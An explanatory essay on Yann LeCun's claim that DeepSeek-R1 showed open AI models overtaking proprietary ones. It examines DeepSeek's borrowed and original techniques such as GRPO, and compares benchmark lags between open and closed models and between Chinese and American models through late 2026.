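# Yann LeCun on DeepSeek: open source overtaking proprietary AI, not China overtaking the United States

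## What LeCun said about DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek is an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, and founded in 2023 by the Chinese quantitative investment fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that set off an argument about who was winning in AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in a widely quoted response that R1 showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, and that people who saw China overtaking the United States had misread the news.

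LeCun's standing came from his research as well as his job at Meta. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). The three won it for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. LeCun had also long campaigned for open AI, which he called the only way to keep the technology safe, according to ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?* He has since left Meta for a new company, AMI Labs.

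### R1 and the alarm it caused

R1 is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it writes out a long series of intermediate steps in which it can try an approach, check it and start again. This helps most with mathematics and programming. OpenAI had made this kind of model famous a few months earlier with o1, but had published little about how it trained o1. DeepSeek relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers, so it needs few worked examples from people. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed comparably to o1. R1 was also far cheaper to use, at $2.20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output against $60 for o1, according to Yicai Global.

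The training cost that frightened investors, about $6 million, was DeepSeek's figure for V3, the general-purpose model it released in December 2024 and then built R1 on. V3 took 2.78 million hours of computing on graphics chips, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about eleven times as many, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek puts pressure on Meta with open source AI models*. The $6 million covers the training of one model, not the cost of running a company that can train it, so it is not comparable to the tens of billions that American firms were spending on data centres. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's costs over its whole history at "well higher than $500M", as NBC Connecticut reported.

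Still, the worry was logical. Share prices rested on the belief that only a handful of companies had the money and chips to build leading models, and that they would earn back what they spent by charging for access. If a small firm could train a comparable model cheaply, the industry might need fewer chips, and customers might stop paying for rival models if the firm then gave its own away. On Monday 27 January, with DeepSeek's app at the top of Apple's free download chart in the United States, the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 per cent and lost almost $600 billion in value, a record for an American company, according to Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025).

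### What "open" means

LeCun's argument depends on the word "open", which people in AI use loosely. A trained language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The owner of a proprietary (or closed) model, such as o1, keeps the weights private, and outsiders send in questions and get answers back. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Open source, strictly speaking, requires releasing everything someone would need to study, change and rebuild the model. Open research means publishing methods and results so that others can build on them, which a laboratory can do without releasing any software.

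LeCun's two examples of openness, PyTorch and Llama, are open in different ways. PyTorch, a free library of code for building and training neural networks, began at Meta and is open source in the strict sense. Llama, Meta's family of language models, is open-weight. Meta let people download the weights under its own licence but did not release the training data. Critics have long objected to calling that open source. In *Open Source Wins*, David Cox of IBM complained of "so-called open models" whose developers disclosed nothing about their training sets and limited how much revenue users could make. DeepSeek did not release R1's training data either, so readers can check LeCun's claim about "open source models" only as a claim about open weights.

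### The post and the market

LeCun published the January post on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, on 24 January, four days after R1's release. He posted the same words on LinkedIn and on X, and Yicai Global dates the X post to the 25th. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) transcribes the Threads version in full. LeCun told people who looked at DeepSeek's performance and thought "China is surpassing the US in AI" that they were reading it wrong, and that the correct reading was "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones."

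LeCun argued that DeepSeek had "profited from open research and open source", such as PyTorch and Llama. He said its researchers had added new ideas to other people's work and published the result, so "everyone can profit from it". He concluded that this was the power of working in the open.

LeCun's post was generous by the standards of that week. On the same day, Neal Khosla called DeepSeek a Chinese state "psyop" on X and claimed its low cost was faked. LeCun credited the company with real invention, and he had praised its work before the panic, calling V3 "excellent" when it came out in December. But he cited no test score in the post and named no proprietary model that an open one had passed.

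The post fits what LeCun was arguing around the time of the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, that open source was the way to get a variety of AI systems that serve people of all languages and cultures. Someone with that goal has little reason to care which country the best model comes from. Capacity's *Meta's AI chief* quotes his remark about open source alongside the LinkedIn version of the post.

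After the market fell, he made a different point on Threads. Capacity quotes him calling the sell-off "woefully unjustified" and the result of a "major misunderstanding" about what AI companies were buying. "Much of those billions are going into infrastructure for inference, not training," he wrote. Inference means running a finished model to answer users. He argued that serving assistants to billions of people takes a great deal of computing, and would take more as models gained video understanding, reasoning and large memories. He left open whether users would pay enough, directly or indirectly, to cover it. The consultancy Global Advisors quotes a stronger wording, in which "most" of the infrastructure cost is for inference. LeCun gave no figures for either version.

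LeCun had a good case on one point. Reasoning models such as R1 produce far more text per question than ordinary chatbots, so their spread increases demand for inference. But DeepSeek had undercut its rivals on inference too. It charged $2.20 for output, about a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's $60. A low price doesn't prove a low cost, but investors could reasonably take it as a sign that running models might also become much cheaper. LeCun's distinction between training and inference answers the fear about the $6 million training figure better than it answers the fear about low inference prices.

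### The Sputnik comparison

The best-known statement of the opposite reading came two days after LeCun's post, on Sunday 26 January, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch shocked Americans who had assumed they were ahead, and the US government responded by founding NASA and spending heavily on science and technical education. Calling something a Sputnik moment therefore means that a rival power has taken the lead and that the government should respond.

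The dates show that LeCun's post was not a retort to this phrase, though it is often read as one, and no later post of his that takes up the phrase has come to light. He was responding to a wider concern about China's progress in AI. That concern was evident at Davos in the week of R1's release, where technology executives were talking about how to stay ahead of China. Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, put the American lead in models at "probably a year-plus" but added that the outcome was not a foregone conclusion, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025).

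Andreessen had not settled on one reading. On 24 January, the day of LeCun's post, he had praised R1 as an amazing breakthrough and, being open source, "a profound gift to the world". His own firm, a16z, later judged DeepSeek "not exactly Sputnik" and pointed out that American companies were rushing to use or replicate it. The analogy is weakest here, because American engineers had no such access to Sputnik in 1957. The comparison was still useful in Washington, however. *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) describes calls by Andreessen and others for the government to bolster American AI companies and loosen regulation, and the scepticism of Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, about those calls. The French institute Ifri (2025) wrote instead of a "DeepSeek moment", because its analysts saw the event as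 a step in the technology of language models.

### What Meta had at stake

Meta, LeCun's employer, had reason to like his reading. It had made Llama the leading American open model, but R1 had just outshone Llama, and Meta had no reasoning model on the market. Meta assembled four "war rooms" of engineers to study what DeepSeek had done, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*. LeCun's reading made R1's success evidence that Meta had been right about openness, rather than a Chinese victory at Meta's expense. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took the same view on the company's earnings call on 29 January, saying that the news had "only strengthened our conviction".

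However, he put it in national terms, saying that there would be one open-source standard for the world and that "for our own national advantage it's important that it's an American standard" (Fortune, 2025). In an open letter of July 2024, he had already argued against people who wanted American models closed to keep them out of China's hands. In a passage that Siegler quotes, he wrote that closing the models would not work because America's adversaries are good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive. It would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage, he argued. According to The Japan Times, he had long presented an American open model, used as the foundation for other companies' products, as a key to American dominance over China in AI.

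This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's "everyone can profit from it". If everyone gains when a Chinese laboratory publishes the best open model, it should matter little whose model becomes the standard. LeCun and Zuckerberg can both be right only if they mean different kinds of gain. LeCun meant absolute gains, in that everyone who downloads R1 is better off than before. Zuckerberg cared about relative gains, since the company or country whose model others build on gains influence that the rest do not. On that same call he also made LeCun's point, saying that Meta hoped to adopt DeepSeek's advances "whether it's a Chinese competitor or not."

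The Decoder suspected that LeCun's post was coordinated with one by Zuckerberg, which appeared at almost the same time and promised to spend $60–65 billion that year and to "extend American technology leadership". The timing is the only evidence it offers, and LeCun's record suggests that he was not just serving Meta's interests. He had taken part in weekly arguments among Meta's leaders over whether to open Llama 2, and talk of restricting publications was one of the reasons he later left, according to The French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Meta was less committed to openness than he was. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that the company must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). When Meta released open-weight models again in August 2026, Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs", in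 the words of Nolan (2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He appealed to national advantage in both 2025 and 2026, although his support for open models had wavered in between.

### Four claims

LeCun packed several claims into a few lines, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. Open models are surpassing proprietary ones. This is a claim about a trend, in the plural and the present tense, and R1 alone could not establish it. DeepSeek itself said only that R1 was comparable to o1, and drawing level with one closed model is not the same as passing closed models in general.

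2. DeepSeek built on open work. Its technical papers and code can confirm or refute this. The mere use of PyTorch would not show much, since closed laboratories use it too. For LeCun's purposes the borrowing has to explain some of the success.

3. Everyone can profit from what DeepSeek published. That depends on the licence, and in practice on who has the machines and the skill to use a very large model. "Everyone" also takes in OpenAI and Google, which can adopt DeepSeek's methods and publish nothing in return. The truer this claim is, then, the harder it becomes for open models to stay ahead of closed ones.

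4. National rivalry is the wrong frame. This is partly a judgement about what matters, and no benchmark can settle it. It also depends on how governments behave. Kellogg, who liked the post, remarked on the day it appeared that China's leaders probably did see a contest with the United States.

LeCun presented his reading and the one he rejected as alternatives, but R1 was both open and Chinese, so its success is evidence for both readings. Telling them apart requires looking at open models made outside China and at closed Chinese models. *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) asked whether the real contest was now between open and closed models, but its examples of open models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, were all Chinese, so the same difficulty remains.

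## What DeepSeek took from open work and what it gave back

LeCun's claim that DeepSeek built on open work is the easiest of the four to check, because DeepSeek published long papers about its models and cited what it used. The two most important are the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on the general-purpose model underneath R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the company later expanded for peer review at *Nature*. Both are the company's own accounts, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how much it borrowed from others. The papers are therefore good evidence of what DeepSeek borrowed, though weaker evidence that it borrowed nothing else.

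### The borrowed parts

V3, like nearly every current language model, is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers described in 2017. DeepSeek also used PyTorch, as shown by its command for running R1, which starts with "torchrun", PyTorch's launcher. To generate practice answers during reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used vLLM, an open-source program from Berkeley for running language models quickly. Its engineers wrote their own framework for training V3, but it uses ZeRO, a published method for spreading a model's training memory over many chips.

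DeepSeek drew on more of Meta's work than the two examples LeCun named. Language models normally learn by predicting the next token. Meta researchers proposed in 2024 that a model should learn to predict several at once, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits their work as the inspiration for V3's version. V3 predicts two tokens at a time, and because the second prediction is accepted 85 to 90 per cent of the time, it can generate text about 1.8 times as fast. Another Meta tool, the text classifier fastText, helped DeepSeek collect mathematical text for an earlier model. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, trained the classifier on 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath, an open collection, and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then used it to search Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and after four rounds had 35.5 million pages of mathematics.

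Llama's part in R1 is smaller than the January post suggests. DeepSeek's first language models had a design much like Llama's, but V3's design was quite different, and R1 contains none of Llama's weights. DeepSeek used those weights only in two of the six small models it released alongside R1. The other four started from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek made all six by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It trained them on about 800,000 examples, assembled mostly from its own reasoning models' answers.

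The Chinese model Qwen, one of the open models that helped DeepSeek most, also helped in the development of R1. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on small models failed because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. It saw real gains only after it moved to larger models, including a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

LeCun was right to credit open research, but some of the research DeepSeek used came from companies whose proprietary models he said were falling behind. R1's reinforcement learning method is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. In V3's later training, DeepSeek drew on constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of having a model judge answers against written principles.

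### DeepSeek's own designs

DeepSeek's main inventions in V3 made a large model cheaper to train and run. As a transformer generates text, it stores data about every earlier token to avoid processing the whole text again, and on long texts this data takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses each token's data into a short list of numbers and expands it when needed. The stored data is much smaller than with Llama's method, according to *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models. The memory saving matters especially for R1, which averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a 2024 mathematics competition set.

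V3 is also a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion weights, many of them in small sub-networks called experts, and sends each token through only a few experts, so each token uses about 37 billion weights. Google researchers had built such models years before. DeepSeek split the experts into smaller ones and found a new way to balance the load among them. Earlier designs penalised a model during training for overusing some experts, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bonus to each expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After every training step, it lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

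The third saving came from doing most of V3's heavy calculation with less precise 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. A few very large values can ruin the accuracy of 8-bit calculations, so DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small groups. In trials on two smaller models, the loss (the measure of error in training) stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result. DeepSeek cites other researchers' published work on 8-bit training but says it was the first to show that the approach works on a model this large.

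### Group relative policy optimization

Of DeepSeek's inventions, other researchers have most widely adopted R1's reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Shao and colleagues introduced it in February 2024, almost a year before R1.

Any such method has to decide whether an answer was better or worse than expected. PPO does this with a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, that learns to predict the score. The second network takes a lot of memory, and its predictions are poor when a model reasons at length, because the model may later abandon what it wrote first. GRPO does without the second network and compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question:

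1. The model writes several answers to one question. For R1, DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program scores each answer. In mathematics, an answer gets 1 if its final result matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. In programming, the program runs the code against a set of tests.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the answer's "advantage".
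4. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. A cap limits how much any one answer counts, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one of the four is right, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four are right, or all wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

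DeepSeek first applied the method to V3's base model without showing it any worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added training on readable examples to make R1.

GRPO's advantage over PPO is mostly practical. When DeepSeek compared the two on a smaller model, PPO did much worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO saved DeepSeek memory and effort, but another method might also have produced R1's results. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of training R1 from V3's base model at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This was much less than V3 cost, and anyone who already had a strong base model could afford to try the method.

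### What others did with it

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models, and put R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed: scoring each step of the reasoning, and searching through possible solutions as game-playing programs do. Such results can save other laboratories months of work, and companies seldom publish them.

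Others quickly built on what DeepSeek released. Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models, started an open reproduction of R1. *SEED-GRPO* (2025), which modifies DeepSeek's GRPO training method, cites two open-source systems for the same kind of training, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO. By April 2025, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covered GRPO alongside PPO. DeepSeek's attention design spread too. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites work by Ji and colleagues on adapting it to any transformer-based language model.

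Researchers also proposed corrections to the method. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) explains that Liu and colleagues suggested no longer dividing by the standard deviation or by the length of the answer. In the example with one right answer in four, the advantages would then be +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Researchers were still studying how these versions relate in July 2026, when *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) came out.

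The clearest example of open work drawing on DeepSeek's ideas is SWE-RL, a coding system from Meta. Meta's researchers trained it with GRPO, DeepSeek's training method, scoring each proposed repair by its similarity to the one programmers had made. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that SWE-RL solved 41.0 per cent of a human-checked set of real software problems, the best result for a medium-sized model. Meta had helped DeepSeek with multi-token prediction and got a training method in return, which is the kind of exchange LeCun described. Meta's Llama 4 also uses a mixture of experts, as V3 does, but that idea was too old and widespread to credit to DeepSeek.

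"Everyone can profit" is still too strong if it means that everyone can run R1. DeepSeek's own example uses 16 high-end Nvidia chips in two machines, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the recommended set-up for V3, which is the same size, could burden small teams. The distilled models partly solve this problem. The smallest has 1.5 billion weights, few enough for an ordinary laptop. It scored 28.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, against 9.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 33.8 on graduate-level science questions, against GPT-4o's 49.9.

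### What DeepSeek kept back

DeepSeek did not publish the 14.8 trillion tokens of text it used to train V3. *DeepSeek-R1* announces a public release of the data from R1's later training, but has "xxx" in place of the address. The journal's reviewers received that data as an attachment. The code the paper points to is for running the models, not training them. Someone with enough chips could therefore train a model using DeepSeek's methods, but could not rebuild R1.

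Withholding training data, as DeepSeek did with R1, is normal for models that people call open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's strict definition. Mozilla also notes that a Swiss public consortium has published a model's weights, data and training code, so full release is possible. But a company that publishes its data shows competitors how it chose its text, and may expose itself to copyright claims. The missing data does little to weaken LeCun's claim that others can profit, because most users want the weights and most researchers want the method, but it makes it harder to settle where R1's abilities came from.

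### OpenAI's allegation

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had distilled its closed models. If that is true, R1 was partly a product of proprietary work, and its success is weaker evidence that open models can pass closed ones on their own. DeepSeek's own results show how much distillation can improve a model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6 per cent when DeepSeek trained it on the R1 distillation data instead.

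DeepSeek answered in the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* that it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly. According to the two papers, the examples used in the later stages of training came mainly from DeepSeek's own models, and people checked or rewrote some of them.

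DeepSeek also ran an experiment on a small Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, so the model could not have learned from o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9 for Qwen's own instruction-trained version. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without o1's output. It does not settle whether V3, a different model trained on different data, learned from o1, and the score is far below R1's 79.8 per cent.

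Based on this evidence, some of OpenAI's output reached R1's base model, but the papers neither prove nor rule out deliberate copying. To settle that question, outsiders would need the training data or OpenAI's records of who used its service. American companies were still making similar accusations against Chinese developers in 2026, but an accusation about a later model is not evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1.

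### A focused team or open work

Andriy Burkov, who writes textbooks on machine learning, credited a small, focused team rather than openness. The papers' contributor lists give his view some support. *DeepSeekMath* had eleven authors, and at least eight of them were among the eighteen core contributors to R1, so largely the same group developed the method and then applied it at scale. Openness also cannot explain why DeepSeek succeeded where others did not, because its rivals could use the same papers and software. Meta had PyTorch, Llama and far more money, but still had no model to rival R1.

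Burkov and LeCun could both be right. A focused team may explain why DeepSeek succeeded before others that could have, and open work may explain why a company of its size could succeed at all. The papers can show which ideas, programs and weights went into R1, but not that R1 would have failed without them. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own training framework, so they could probably have written a substitute for vLLM, and they could have made the small models from Qwen alone. R1 is much harder to imagine without the transformer or PPO, but OpenAI and Google also depend on published research like this. LeCun's claim that DeepSeek built on open work is therefore well supported. It is plausible but unproven that this explains DeepSeek's success.

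### Whether the debt was an American loss

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts that DeepSeek owed something to Llama but draws the opposite lesson from LeCun's. He argues that Meta gave away an American advantage and a Chinese competitor used it. LeCun replied that open research has only winners, but both countries can gain from it while the American lead shrinks, which was Marcus's complaint.

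Marcus overstates Llama's importance. If Meta had kept it closed, DeepSeek would have lost an early design to imitate and the starting point for two small models. Qwen could have replaced Llama as that starting point, since the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, slightly ahead of the distilled Llama model with 70 billion, at 70.0. DeepSeek most needed the American work in published papers, and keeping those secret would have hurt American companies as well. OpenAI, for example, built its GPT models on the transformer, which it learned about from Google's paper.

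## Whether open models passed closed ones, or China passed the United States

LeCun's claim that open models were surpassing proprietary ones was premature in January 2025. R1 came close to the best closed models but did not pass them, and the leading open models have stayed a few months behind ever since. The claim he rejected, that China was surpassing the United States, is also wrong about the best models. Both claims are true of part of the field, though, because the best open models in China are at least as good as the closed ones there, and Chinese open models are ahead of American open ones.

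### R1 against o1

DeepSeek claimed only that R1 was comparable to o1, and R1's scores were uneven. It did best on problems whose answers a program can check. It solved 97.3 per cent of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and ranked above 96.3 per cent of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. But it correctly answered only 30.1 per cent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering, sometimes generated more reasoning than simple questions needed, and could not use a search engine or a calculator.

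Two experienced users of these models preferred the closed ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, judged R1 "still a notch below o1" in output quality, and further behind o1 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version. In February 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, recommended Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, all closed products, to most people. His guide *Which AI to Use Now* listed R1 among the options for specialised users and called it "remarkably capable (and free)". Mollick was judging apps as well as the models inside them, so his advice is weaker evidence about R1 itself.

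Later measurements agree with them. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. In its data up to December 2025, R1 scores 139.3 and o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released eleven days after R1, scores 141.0. The margins of error overlap, so the two may be equally good. But OpenAI's larger o3 scores 146.8. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a month before LeCun's post, but did not release it to the public until April 2025.

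### Measuring the lag

The usual way to test LeCun's claim about a trend is to measure how long open models take to match closed models' scores. Sebastian Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. He counted the days from the public release of an open model's weights back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

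For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows daily until a better open model comes out, so it is smallest when measured at release.

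| Open model | Developer | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

These figures don't show open models steadily catching up. R1, the model that prompted LeCun's claim, lagged almost twice as long as Llama 3.1 had six months earlier. R1's 130-day lag goes back to 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, so on this index R1 had only reached the level of that early version of o1. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag in the table, but its lag is only a week shorter than Llama 3.1's. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in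 which case open models are further behind the best existing models than the table shows.

### Why estimates differ

Epoch AI's averages for the lag of open models behind closed ones are close to Raschka's figures. Epoch put the lag at three months in October 2025 and, in May 2026, at four months for the period since January. But in 2024 Epoch put Llama 3.1 405B about 16 months behind GPT-4, while Raschka puts the same model's lag at 71 days.

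Both figures are right because they count from the releases of different closed models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and people waited 16 months for an open model as good, Llama 3.1. But Llama 3.1 was well ahead of GPT-4 and almost matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 71 days earlier.

Small differences in score can also change a lag a great deal, so differences of a few weeks between models mean little. In Epoch's October 2025 data, GPT-4o scores 128.4 and Llama 3.1 405B scores 128.1. If Llama had scored half a point more, it would have passed GPT-4o and been compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, for a lag of only 33 days. If it had scored a point and a half less, it would have been compared with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, and the lag would have been over four months.

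Another method gives LeCun's timing more support. It sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark and measures how long after the first closed model an open one crossed each of them. Across 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. Llama 3.1 does worse here than in Raschka's table because it gets no credit for exceeding a threshold, and the measure includes the long delays on the many thresholds that GPT-4 had crossed well before it. R1 crossed thresholds that o1-preview had reached only four months earlier. So LeCun may well have been writing when open models were closest to the frontier, though they were still behind.

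In the same comparison, open models were four to six months behind closed ones in 2026 on benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers train on public test questions or very similar ones, which is harder to do with private tests. Distillation from closed models could also keep the lag short on the kinds of tasks it covers. The private figure may be somewhat too high, though, because testers often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

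In results that Amazon (2026) published with its own open model, Ergo, the ranking of open and closed models depended on the test. On DeepSWE, a common benchmark for software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and beat two leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. Taken alone, that result would support LeCun's claim that open models are overtaking closed ones. Amazon also tested the models on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training data. On those, Kimi scored 58.6, against 85.3 for Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for Astra. The choice of tasks may have favoured Ergo, but it scored 65.4, also far below both closed models.

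Even so, open models lead in some areas. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 immediately took first place in a contest where developers compare website code without knowing which model wrote it. Closed models kept a large lead in professional knowledge work and in finding facts scattered through very long documents. Most of these scores came from the companies selling the models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for some specialised abilities, such as about seven months on a furniture-assembly test and six to seven months in cyber capability.

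Two analyses suggest that open models are catching up faster than the lags imply. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). In each era, a closed laboratory jumps ahead and others work out how it did so. The analysts found that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the one before to match the first closed model. This trend comes from three cases, on benchmarks they chose themselves, and open models were still following closed ones in every era.

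Mozilla's analysis is the best evidence that open models could end up "surpassing" closed ones, as LeCun put it. Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, but their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla campaigns for open source and calls its calculation simplified, and growth rates like these seldom stay fixed for a year.

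### China and the United States

Epoch AI found, in data running to December 2025, that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Raschka's figures are more recent. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model was at most 93 days behind the American leader on his index. That is less than half of Epoch's average, but Epoch uses a different index and averages over almost three years, while Raschka's figure is for a single day, so the two figures do not prove that China has closed half the gap.

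Kimi's 93-day lag is also the lag between open and closed models, because the best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese. The table below separates openness from nationality by listing a leading closed model and a leading open one from each country, with scores from Epoch AI's May 2026 data.

| | Closed | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-5.5 Pro: 159.4 | gpt-oss-120b: 140.8 |
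| China | Qwen 3.6 Plus: 149.1 | Kimi K2.6: 151.6 |

Among Chinese models, the open Kimi K2.6 was slightly ahead. A preview of Alibaba's larger, closed Qwen 3.6 Max also scored below it, at 150.2. The margins of error are several points wide, so the two may be tied, but Chinese companies clearly were not getting better results by keeping their models closed. This supports LeCun's reading that open models were overtaking proprietary ones. Among open models, the Chinese one was almost 11 points ahead of the American one, which supports the reading he called wrong, that China was overtaking the United States.

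A few American companies with closed models (the top-left cell) were ahead of everyone else, including other American developers who released their weights. The leading companies also had the most money and chips, so their lead doesn't prove that keeping models closed makes them better. OpenAI released the weak American open model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025 as a much smaller model than its flagship, so its score reflects what OpenAI chose to release more than what American engineers could build.

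### American open models and Meta's return

If LeCun was right that openness itself was driving progress, strong open models should have come from several countries. For more than a year after R1, they came mostly from China. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two new American releases, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Beam from the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have ranked above the best Western one in October 2026. He judged that the two releases had roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models.

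Meta was largely responsible for the shortage. It released no major language model for a year after Llama 4 in April 2025. Its next one, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was its first without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow, as Ars Technica reported in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). An upgrade, Muse Spark 1.1, arrived in July. Meta was moving away from openness for well over a year after LeCun offered Llama as an example of it.

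In August 2026 Meta changed course again and released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, Thurrott reported in *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version*. Meta also promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It seems to have done so on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, which Lambert thinks is version 1.2 with extra safety training. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two linked Apple desktop computers.

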